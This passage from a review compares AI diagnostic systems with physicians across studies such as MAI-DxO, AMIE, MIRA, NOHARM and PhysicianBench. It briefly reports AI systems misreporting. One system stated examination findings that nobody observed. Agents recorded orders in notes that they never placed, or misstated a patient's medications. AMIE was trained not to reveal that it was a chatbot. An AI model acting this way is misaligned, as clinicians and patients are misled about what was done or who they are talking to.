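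- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests have valid names and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After the roles debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. It stops when its confidence in the leading condition passes a set threshold. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of consecutive questions and examination findings. Each test costs what a large American health system charged for it in 2023. In one version, the software keeps a running total of costs, and the panel can cancel a test after seeing its price.

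In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI, an EEG and other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. When the same model ran inside MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to something in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the gatekeeper replied that the patient had drunk some. A toxic alcohol test then found raised acetone, which the body makes from the isopropyl alcohol in some sanitisers. The bill came to $795, including at least $300 for the visit.

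Arithmetic shows why the question was such good value. Suppose the panel thought there was a 10% chance that the patient had drunk sanitiser, that 80% of patients who had would admit it, and that 1% of the others would say yes by mistake. Of 1,000 such patients, 80 would correctly say yes and nine would say yes by mistake. A "yes" would therefore raise the probability from 10% to about 90%, at no extra cost once the visit had begun. An MRI could cost far more and barely change the probability.

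The researchers chose this example to show their system at its best, so the averages matter more. The averages come from the preprint Microsoft released in June 2025. Every version of MAI-DxO in the table used o3.

| Diagnostician | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
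| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels together | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nearly all of the lead over physicians came from o3, which beat them by 59 points with only a short instruction. Adding a single panel raised its accuracy by about three points at most, which was not statistically significant, but cut the cost sharply. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average improvement across the models was 11 points. The results are therefore better evidence that such software can reduce a strong model's costs than that it can improve its diagnoses.

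o3 also marked the answers, so the marks might have been biased towards its own. Physicians checked the marks on 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones, and disagreed with five of the 112, four of which were too strict. The system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, which the developers had not looked at until the design was final.

### From fourfold to twofold

The preprint reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians, but the *Science* paper of 22 October 2026 reported that it was a little over twice as accurate. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the figures that explain the change.

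| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, physicians without references | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 60 |
| *Science*, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 |
| *Science*, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 47 |

The system did about as well as before against physicians without references, and almost the whole fall in the ratio came from letting physicians look things up. The ratio is also a poor measure when one score is very low. A 14-point increase in the physicians' accuracy cut it from 3.8 to 2.3, but the system still solved 47 more cases in every hundred than they did.

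The preprint's rule was meant to keep physicians from searching the symptoms, because the cases are online and they might have found the published answers. It was also meant to keep them from seeing the AI summaries that some search engines show. But a doctor who consults nothing about a baffling illness is doing the job badly, so 20% is not a fair estimate of what physicians can do, and the 36% in the later paper is a better one.

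Other features of the test probably held the physicians back. In the preprint, 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience worked through a text-chat window and could not consult colleagues. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Few doctors would settle a case that merited a teaching-hospital conference that quickly. More time and colleagues to consult would presumably raise the 36% figure further, though it would have to more than double to reach 83%.

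### Rare puzzles and ordinary patients

The *New England Journal* chooses its conferences because they are difficult and instructive. Seventeen of the 21 physicians in the preprint worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. A family doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would normally send the patient to an oncologist, who would arrange the advanced tests. In the study, generalists had to do work that they would usually refer to specialists.

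The system's score is also a limited guide to how it would perform in a clinic, where serious illness is rarer. Every patient in the 304 cases had a serious illness, and Nori and colleagues concede that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find disease in a healthy person. If ten of 1,000 patients with vague symptoms have a certain rare disease, and a system recognises eight of the ten but wrongly diagnoses the disease in 5% of the other 990, about 58 people will receive the diagnosis and only eight will have it. The same system could score 80% on a set of cases made up of rare diseases.

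Microsoft's team responded by adding a second set of cases in the *Science* paper, from ordinary emergency admissions. EconoTimes reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% of them and physicians 47%. This 33-point lead was smaller than the lead on the rare cases, as one would expect if generalists do relatively better on illnesses they see every week. But it was still large, so the choice of rare cases can't be the main reason the system outperforms physicians.

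These cases come from MIMIC, a research collection of anonymised hospital records, and are closer in form to discharge summaries, according to Nori, Daswani and colleagues on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*. Hospitals write discharge summaries after reaching a diagnosis, so the facts in them may already point towards it. MIMIC's records come from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that also supplied Brodeur's 76 patients, so the two best-known comparisons on ordinary emergency cases both reflect the patients and habits of one hospital.

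Pricing the tests was an advance on earlier studies, which put no limit on the tests a model could order. In the *Science* version, a cost-conscious setting of MAI-DxO scored 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. But price is an incomplete penalty for over-testing because, as the preprint acknowledges, it leaves out pain, delay and the risk of a biopsy.

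It also leaves out false alarms. If a test is wrongly positive in 5% of people without the disease, a healthy person who has 20 such independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Each false positive may lead to further tests. In SDBench, the gatekeeper invents missing results that fit the rest of the case, so an unnecessary test seldom produces a misleading result. A model that over-tested would have higher costs in SDBench, but it would probably avoid most of the confusion that over-testing causes in a hospital.

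### Findings that someone has already put into words

Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, contrasted the new test with older ones in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said. MAI-DxO does have to ask for its information, but the gatekeeper answers in accurate clinical language. A real patient might have forgotten the hand sanitiser, denied drinking it or described the symptoms in a way that suggested another diagnosis. The physicians in the test were also at a disadvantage because they could not watch the patient's face when they asked questions.

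Brodeur's emergency records were messier, but nurses and doctors had still examined the patients and decided what to write down. The paper emphasises that the study tested only text and that existing models seem weaker at reasoning about sounds and images.

Buckley and colleagues, who also built CaBot, made CPC-Bench from 7,102 of the *New England Journal*'s case conferences, the oldest from 1923, and 1,021 of its image quizzes. On 377 recent conferences, o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% and among its first ten in 84%, outperforming a group of 20 physicians. It chose a suitable next test 98% of the time. The models did less well at searching the medical literature and on the image quizzes, where o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right only 67% of the time. When a case conference describes a scan in words, a radiologist has already interpreted the image, which is harder for the models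 than working from text.

The model that scored 60% on CPC-Bench scored 78.6% on SDBench, where it began with far less information. The most likely explanation is that SDBench lets the diagnostician order the biopsy or blood test that settles the question, whereas the diagnostician in a case conference traditionally has to make a diagnosis without that result. The two benchmarks are also marked differently. A higher percentage on SDBench than on CPC-Bench therefore doesn't mean that a system has become a better diagnostician.

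A study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, also released case information in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers gave 29 standard cases to 21 general models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. All the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at producing a differential diagnosis. This may be compatible with the emergency department result, in which o1's lead was largest at triage, because the two studies used different standards. Medical students marked the 21 models against the MSD Manual, a standard reference work, while Brodeur's team compared o1 with two doctors. A model's list can fall well short of a textbook's and still include more possibilities than a physician's. The Mass General Brigham study shows that a score for the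 final diagnosis is a poor measure of how well a model handled the uncertainty before it.

### Typical physicians and the best specialists

Together, these results are strong evidence that AI outperforms a typical generalist at diagnosing illness from text, across several models and in both rare and ordinary cases. Letting physicians use their references narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models tested are all well behind current ones, so the gap has probably grown. The emergency department study alone supports only a modest lead over two internists.

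None of these comparisons included the best specialists, so they don't show whether AI outperforms them. Brodeur and colleagues dropped the word "superhuman" from their title before *Science* published the paper. Microsoft, by contrast, included a section on "explaining superhuman performance" in its preprint and announced the published version under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) pointed out that the doctors in Microsoft's study were not specialists working together on difficult cases.

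The most accurate of the 21 physicians in the preprint reached 41%, below even GPT-4o's 49.3%. The physicians were generalists, so this result gives little evidence of how AI would compare with a haematologist diagnosing a blood disease. The CaBot experiment came closer to testing AI against leading specialists, but the physicians who preferred CaBot's discussions were rating the quality of a written argument.

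An older model's mistakes give some reason for caution. In *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, Litwin and Parente (2026) gave the model 20 of the journal's multiple-choice case challenges, with the images, several times each. It was right about half the time, significantly more often than readers of the journal's website. It was right every time on nine cases and wrong every time on ten, so asking it again would not have exposed those errors. It also did better on the cases that readers found easier. If newer models share this pattern, they may be least reliable on the cases for which a patient most needs a specialist.

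Microsoft's researchers ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. No single doctor could master everything in the 304 cases, so an AI may outperform individual doctors mainly because it has broader knowledge. The comparison with one physician is the relevant one for a patient in a town with one family doctor, but a patient who can reach a teaching hospital could see a series of specialists instead of relying on MAI-DxO.

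A fair test against specialists would be hard to design, because giving each case to a leading expert in the relevant disease would reveal part of the answer. A rheumatologist who receives a case, for example, will suspect a rheumatic disease. The human team would have to start with a generalist who decides whom to consult, and the researchers would have to count the cost and delay of every referral. MAI-DxO missed about one in six of the difficult cases, so a good team could beat it.

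## AI and physicians in simulated consultations

MAI-DxO had to request each fact, but the answers came from a complete and clearly worded case file. A doctor meeting a new patient starts with a complaint and has to discover the rest by choosing each question based on earlier answers, phrasing it so that the patient understands, noticing when a reply is vague, and deciding when to stop. A written case would list the antacids that the woman with high calcium takes every night, but she may not mention them herself because she thinks of them as a heartburn remedy and doesn't know that they contain calcium.

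If a diagnosis depends on three facts and a doctor has a 90% chance of eliciting each one, all three will emerge in only about 73% of consultations. Even perfect reasoning would often start from an incomplete history, so an AI that excels at written cases could do much worse in conversation. Researchers have tested this mainly with actors playing patients. Most of the best-known studies come from Google, which has been developing AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) for medical consultations.

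### How Google trained AMIE

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. They built it on PaLM 2, a general model from 2023, and fine-tuned it on examination questions, summaries of hospital notes and transcripts of about 89,000 real consultations in the United States. The transcripts had drawbacks as training material because they covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, and were full of slang, interruptions and remarks that made sense only to the people in the room.

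The team therefore had the model generate practice consultations in which it played every role:

1. Software searches the web for the typical patients, symptoms and treatment of a condition, and the model writes a patient vignette from the results.
2. One copy of the model plays the patient described in the vignette. Another plays the doctor, who knows nothing about the patient. A third, the moderator, decides when the conversation has finished.
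3. A critic, who knows the correct diagnosis, comments on the doctor's performance. The doctor then starts again with the same patient, using the comments and the earlier conversation. The model repeats this step once more.
4. The researchers discard conversations in which the doctor failed to reach an accurate diagnosis, and fine-tune the model on the others. The improved model then generates the next batch.

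Each batch began with 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, a 2024 preprint by Tu, Palepu and colleagues, lists the critic's criteria. The simulated doctor had to show empathy, ask no more than one or two questions at a time, gather enough information to identify at least two likely diagnoses, and avoid revealing that it was a chatbot. If the doctor did not ask a woman with high calcium about antacids, the critic could point this out, and the doctor could ask on the next attempt.

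This method gives a model practice with far more diseases than the transcripts contain, but the practice patients were easier than real ones. They were instructed to answer honestly, and a typical conversation had about 21 turns, compared with 150 in the real transcripts.

AMIE composes each reply in three steps. It first summarises what the patient has said, lists possible diagnoses, and notes what information is missing and how urgent the problem seems. It then drafts a reply that asks for the missing information or, if necessary, sends the patient to an emergency department. Finally, it checks the draft for factual errors, repetition and lack of empathy.

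### The first comparison with physicians

Tu's team compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios from Canada, India and the UK. For each scenario, an actor had two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each chat, AMIE or the physician submitted a ranked list of diagnoses and a plan, and three specialists in the relevant field rated them without knowing the source.

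AMIE's first diagnosis was right significantly more often than the physicians', and AMIE stayed ahead when the researchers counted more diagnoses, up to the top ten. The physicians listed only about five diagnoses on average, which put them at a disadvantage when more diagnoses were counted, but not when only the first was. The specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

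The researchers then investigated whether AMIE had asked better questions or made better use of the answers. They gave it the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked for its diagnoses. These were about as accurate as the diagnoses from its own consultations, and both were more accurate than the physicians'. So AMIE was about as good as the physicians at taking a history, and its advantage came from interpreting the information. An LLM marked the diagnoses in this comparison, but its marks had followed the same trends as the specialists' in the main one.

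People who expect the best care to come from clinicians working with AI can also cite this result. If a physician had taken the history and AMIE had interpreted it, little or no diagnostic accuracy would have been lost, and the patient would still have talked to a person.

Khaled Saab and colleagues at Google extended AMIE to interpret skin photographs, electrocardiograms and medical documents in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. The system keeps a running record, hidden from the patient, of the information it still lacks. When a picture could fill a gap, it asks for one and then revises its list of diagnoses. Nagda and colleagues count this study among those in which AI matched or exceeded physicians.

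### Treatment over several visits

In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of AMIE that follows a patient over three visits. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, and had two parts. One talked to the patient while the other spent up to a minute on the treatment plan. The planning part searched 627 clinical guidelines, read the most relevant ones (about six on average), drafted four plans and merged them into one with citations.

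Actors played 100 patients, each of whom had three text consultations with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care physicians. New symptoms and test results arrived between visits. The physicians could consult the same guidelines as AMIE, with no time limit after each consultation. The table gives the share of plans that specialists rated favourably, with AMIE's figure first.

| Specialists' judgement | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
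|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% v 72% | 96% v 80% | 98% v 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% v 66% | 90% v 62% | 94% v 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% v 62% | 95% v 65% | 95% v 67% |

A precise plan names the drug, dose and duration, while a vague one might only recommend an antibiotic. The physicians wrote their plans as free text on a study form. Much of the gap in precision would probably disappear in a clinic, where ordering software would make physicians choose a dose and a pharmacist might check it. Vagueness may also have lowered the physicians' other ratings.

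The physicians were also at a disadvantage because the scenarios followed British guidelines, while they worked in Canada and India. Topol's objection to treating adherence to guidelines as a measure of good care applies here too. On the other hand, the visits were only a day or two apart, even when the scenario put weeks between them, which made it easier for the physicians to remember their patients.

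Specialists and actors also rated skills such as weighing a patient's preferences and adjusting a plan over time. On a typical measure, AMIE did better in 47% of cases and the physicians in 7%. The two often tied, and the remaining cases had no usable rating.

The team also wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. With reference material available, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 47.8% for physicians. On the easier questions, AMIE scored 73.8% and physicians scored 67.4%, but the difference was not significant.

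Newer general models may need less of this special design. In simulations graded by an LLM, AMIE's software greatly improved history-taking by Gemini 1.5 Flash but made little or no difference for the later Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the evidence that medical tuning helps the strongest base models least.

### MIRA and the hospital record

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* on the same day as Liévin's study. It describes MIRA, a system that works inside a simulated hospital record sealed off from real patients. MIRA chats with a second AI that plays the patient, then chooses from more than 85,000 options to order blood tests, cultures and scans. It revises its diagnoses as the results arrive. It can then prescribe drugs, schedule an operation or admit the patient, using the same coding systems as real hospitals.

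The researchers ran MIRA on more than 500 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, part of the collection of anonymised records that Microsoft also used. MIRA and two groups of physicians worked through 311 of these under the same conditions. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* gives the accuracy as 87.8% for MIRA, 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of four trainees and two fully qualified physicians. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), attributes the 78.1% to six physicians, apparently through a mix-up of the two groups.

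MIRA ordered roughly twice as many tests as the physicians, which, as The Next Web points out, can inflate an accuracy score. In a real hospital, the extra tests would also cause more false alarms. Setting the same limit on testing for both sides would allow a fairer comparison of their reasoning.

MIRA also had less history-taking to do than AMIE. The simulated patient could repeat only what a clinician had already written in the notes, so someone had asked the important questions before MIRA began. The study is therefore stronger evidence about ordering and interpreting tests than about interviewing patients. MIRA's models were about two years old when the study appeared, so a current version would probably be more accurate, though it would not necessarily order fewer tests.

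### Live audio and video

Google DeepMind announced AI co-clinician, a system for live video consultations, on 30 April 2026 in *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026). Its Talker talks with the patient, while its Planner tracks the symptoms and chooses what the Talker asks or examines next. Shah and colleagues compared the system with three primary care physicians on 20 scenarios, in which ten trainee doctors played the patients and scored the consultations.

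The physicians were better overall. The researchers scored each scenario in seven areas, such as history-taking and treatment, which gave 140 comparisons. The physicians won 72, AI co-clinician won 19, and 49 were ties. The AI matched the physicians at triage but detected only 67% of warning signs, while the physicians detected 87%. In a case of depression, for instance, it did not properly check for thoughts of self-harm.

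The AI could conduct parts of a physical examination. It watched one patient use an inhaler and corrected the patient's technique. But it told another patient to "follow my finger", although it had no finger. More seriously, it sometimes reported findings that nobody had observed, including sounds a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. It had apparently inferred them from what usually accompanies the suspected disease. A clinician who later read such a finding in the notes would have no reason to doubt it.

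Three months later, Nagda and colleagues reported much better results for AMIE on video. They added a third part to the system, which detects signs such as a cough in the video and audio and keeps a list of them, so that the Talker can respond quickly and still take earlier events into account. The average delay before a reply was 2.6 seconds, down from 21.4 seconds with the earlier design. Fifteen professional actors played 100 scenarios, and ten physicians provided the comparison. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 91% of cases and the physicians' in 77%. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's first three in 98% of cases and among the physicians' first three in 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

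The table compares the two video studies by their marks for how well each consultation met the needs of the case.

| Area | AI co-clinician | Physicians in that study | AMIE on video | Physicians in that study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 51% | 73% | 74% | 47% |
| Treatment | 69% | 88% | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 75% | 92% | 85% | 68% |

The AI went from behind to ahead in every row, but the physicians' scores changed even more than the AI's. The two studies used different cases, marking schemes, markers and physicians. Shah's team used experienced doctors from two leading teaching hospitals, who knew the researchers were comparing them with AI. The people scoring them also knew when they were talking to a physician. Nagda's ten physicians had an average of 4.5 years' experience after training, and a separate panel of doctors marked their work. The newer system outperformed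 the earlier design in Google's automated tests, so some of the improvement is real, but it is smaller than it appears in the table.

AMIE scored much higher than the physicians on examination because it routinely guided patients through movements and other checks, while the physicians mostly asked questions. But a text-only version of AMIE, which could not see the patient, was about as accurate, so the additional examination did not noticeably improve the diagnoses, at least in these scenarios. AMIE also made visual mistakes, such as not noticing that a patient had moved the left knee instead of the right. In separate automated tests, it scored 3% at recognising nystagmus (involuntary eye movements) and 24% at recognising tremor, both of which can be important signs of neurological disease.

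### Text chat, actors and scripts

The most common objection to the early AMIE studies is that physicians rarely conduct a whole consultation by typing. Those in the first study had two practice sessions, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of typed conversations. This probably lowered the physicians' scores. But physicians tested later spoke to their patients on an ordinary video call, and AMIE still ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, so unfamiliarity with text chat can't explain all of its advantage in diagnosis.

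The use of actors is a more serious limitation, because real patients may not know which of their symptoms are related to their illness. The actors in Tu's first study were medical students, trainee doctors and nurse practitioners, who knew which details mattered and how to describe them. Liévin's team wrote some scenarios in which the patient did not tell the whole truth, but the actor still knew the truth and when to reveal it.

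Tu and colleagues used an LLM to simulate patients with different personalities. AMIE performed well with most of them but was less accurate with patients who had poor English. Doctors also find such patients harder, and the researchers did not test physicians on them, so the result does not show whether AMIE or physicians would do better.

Nearly all the patients in the first study had a disease to find, as in Microsoft's difficult cases. Much of primary care consists of ruling disease out, but only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed mainly around patients with no new concerning diagnosis. AMIE seemed to keep its lead in those ten, but they are too few to be sure. The video study included some patients whose complaints had resolved, but it left out skin diseases and anything else that actors could not convincingly imitate.

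In a consultation by text or video, neither the AI nor the physician can feel an abdomen or listen to a chest. The comparisons are therefore fair tests of remote consultations, but they are weaker evidence about in-person visits, where a physician can examine the patient.

Google funded both video studies, and its employees made up most of the research teams. Outside physicians graded AMIE's consultations, which limits Google's influence on the scores but not on the choice of scenarios and measures. Tu's, Liévin's and Nagda's teams all compared AMIE with primary care physicians, so their results do not show that it can outperform a specialist. According to Nagda and colleagues, AI has produced breast cancer management plans comparable to those of oncology fellows, who are still training in the specialty.

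### How much the empathy ratings mean

In the first AMIE study, actors rated the software as more empathetic than the physicians. Google had trained AMIE to show empathy, using a critic model that rewarded it in practice conversations, and AMIE checked every draft reply for empathy before sending it. Its replies were also much longer than the physicians'. Adding a sympathetic sentence takes a chatbot almost no time, but a physician with 20 minutes to type an entire consultation may leave it out to ask another question.

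AMIE's advantage was less clear when the physicians could speak. In the video study, the actors' empathy ratings did not differ significantly between AMIE and the physicians. Their ratings for building rapport favoured the physicians, but not significantly. The doctors who watched the recordings still rated AMIE as more empathetic, 82% to 71%. The physicians had their cameras off, so the actors could not see them nod, smile or look concerned.

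Such ratings are also less reliable than the marks for clinical work. In Shah's study, two actors independently played ten of the scenarios, and the researchers measured how closely they agreed in ranking the physicians and AI systems, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Agreement was 0.92 for the total clinical score, 0.44 for empathy, and −0.06 for how well the doctor addressed the patient's concerns. A system's average empathy score may therefore depend heavily on who played the patient.

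Actors also have nothing at stake. An actor pretending to have cancer can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but does not need comforting. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes Google's later test of AMIE in a real clinic. Shah and colleagues report that the patients there rated AMIE's empathy considerably lower than actors had.

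## Errors that diagnostic scores miss

In Google's video study, AMIE's first diagnosis was right more often than the physicians', but patients' safety also depends on how dangerous the wrong diagnoses were. The physicians would have been safer if AMIE's mistakes had sent people with heart attacks home while theirs, though more frequent, had only delayed treatment for hay fever.

Harmful advice is an error of commission, and leaving out something the patient needs is an error of omission. Doctors often prescribe a thiazide to people who have had kidney stones, but recommending one to a woman who also has high calcium would be an error of commission, because the drug can raise her calcium further. Failing to recommend a parathyroid hormone test for her would be an error of omission. A chatbot could make either error after naming the right disease, and its diagnostic score would not change.

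Severity weighting counts each error according to the harm it could do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced a safety test called NOHARM in *First, do NOHARM*. The test's current version counts a moderate error as eight mild ones and a severe error as 24. The table applies those weights to invented results for 100 patients.

| | Correct plans | Mild errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors | Weighted harm |
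|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| System B | 90 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 93 |
| Physicians | 85 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 36 |

The two systems are equally accurate, but System B does more than five times as much harm as System A. It also does more harm than the physicians, although it is right more often. This comparison with the physicians depends heavily on the weights. If a moderate error counted as two mild ones and a severe error as three, System B and the physicians would tie at 18. Wu's team chose weights that could be changed slightly with little effect on the models' ranking, so the number 24 does not measure how much worse a severe error is for a patient.

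### Harm in 100 real consultations

NOHARM uses 100 electronic consultations from Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist about a patient. The researchers asked eight LLMs for good and bad recommendations in each case, then merged the duplicates. This left 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug at a stated dose. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A high rating meant that omitting the action could harm the patient, and a low rating meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

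The first version, from December 2025, tested 31 models. The worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of the cases and the best model's in about 9%. Only reassuring every patient could have caused severe harm in 29%, so by this measure even the worst model was better than no advice. Nobody acted on the advice, and Wu and colleagues say these rates don't estimate how often patients would be harmed in practice.

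Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors, so a model can be dangerous because it is too cautious. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best at avoiding recommendations of doubtful value, but its plans were the least complete. When the researchers told GPT-5 to recommend more freely, its advice became safer. The same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, presumably because it already recommended a great deal.

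Some of these omissions would not affect a patient's care. A doctor who asks a chatbot about one drug may already have ordered the obvious test that the answer leaves out, but a patient who asks the same question alone has no doctor to catch the omission.

Errors of commission were rarer but could be just as serious. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had turned blue and had unstable blood pressure after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, but she wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest safety score in the first version of the test, advised a slower infusion, with other drugs given beforehand to reduce the reaction.

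Scores on other tests only partly predicted safety. Safety had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.64 with scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. These correlations leave about 60% of the variation in safety unexplained. Safety did not correlate significantly with scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, perhaps because most models now do so well on it.

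Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases, using web search and reference works but no AI. The best model's safety score was 9.7 percentage points higher than theirs, and theirs was 19.2 points higher than the weakest models'. The average model was significantly more likely than the physicians to include every important action. But picking the best of 31 models after seeing the scores slightly favors AI, and the physicians were generalists answering questions that another generalist had needed to ask a specialist. The result suggests that the best models give safer advice than a generalist working alone, but it doesn't show that they are safer than the specialist.

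### Confidence and new evidence

A doctor could catch more errors if a system reported low confidence in the answers most likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them will be correct.

Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. A system that gets 80 of 100 cases right and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. Suppose another system also gets 80 cases right, but states 95% confidence in 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% confidence in the other 20, of which four are right. A doctor who checked only the 20 low-confidence answers would find 16 of the 20 errors.

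Confidence should also change when new facts arrive. Medical schools test this with script concordance questions, which *ER-Reason* (2025) describes as asking how much a new piece of evidence should change a clinician's belief in a hypothesis. For the woman with high calcium, the hypothesis might be primary hyperparathyroidism, and the new fact might be a normal parathyroid hormone level. This result points towards an overactive gland, because high calcium should suppress the hormone, but a beginner might think it makes the disease less likely.

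The answers run from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and the choices of a panel of experienced clinicians determine the marks. Under the usual scoring method, if six of ten panel members choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, then +1 earns full marks, +2 earns half, 0 earns a sixth and −1 earns nothing.

McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such questions from ten international datasets and published the work first as a preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, and then in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* reports that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents and attending physicians. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the shortfall to overconfidence. According to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy also found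 that the models gave too much weight to trivial details and that some tuning meant to make them more helpful had made them more overconfident.

This is one of the few written tests on which physicians have clearly beaten AI, and the result fits the finding that o1-preview estimated probabilities only slightly better than GPT-4. But answers are scored against the panel's opinion, so a model that judged the evidence better than the panel would lose marks. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

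Current agents search for information and take several steps before answering, but they may still commit to an answer too readily. Scale Labs tested 16 of them on tasks that required evidence about patients and the relevant policies. The best was right 76.1% of the time. When the testers also required a sound investigation, the agents' scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points. Every agent also gave answers in cases where it should have declined to.

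### Long tasks in a health record

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, tested whether agents could carry a case through to the end. They adapted 100 tasks from consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and loaded real, anonymised patient records into a working health record system. In one task, the agent must find a 72-year-old man's cholesterol results and a scan of calcium in his heart's arteries, estimate his risk of a heart attack or stroke, and order a strong dose of a statin. Tasks take an average of 27 tool calls, which are requests to search the record, place an order or write a document. Each task has an average of nearly seven checkpoints, and the agent must pass all of them to succeed.

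The table shows the results for five of the 12 models.

| Model | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% |

Small failures add up over a long task, so even a model that knows as much medicine as GPT-5.5 can get a score that seems poor. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 46% of the tasks. The last column may be more worrying for a hospital. GPT-5.5 completed about 57% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, so on roughly three in ten tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others with the same patient and instructions.

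Outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right general plan but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Sometimes an agent wrote the correct order in its note but never placed it, so a doctor reading the note would assume the test had been ordered. Claude Opus 4.6 also stated that a patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine, although the record listed it.

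The main results include no score for doctors, who also forget details and would probably fail some checkpoints. The benchmark is good evidence that these agents were not ready to manage such cases unsupervised, but it doesn't show that they were worse than doctors.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that can advise people how soon to see a doctor. Two days later a team at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues report the chatbot's answers to 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. It had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

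The headlines focused on the emergencies, 52% of which the chatbot rated as less urgent than they were. That figure comes from 64 replies about only two conditions. The chatbot underrated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot sent all 128 of these cases to the emergency department.

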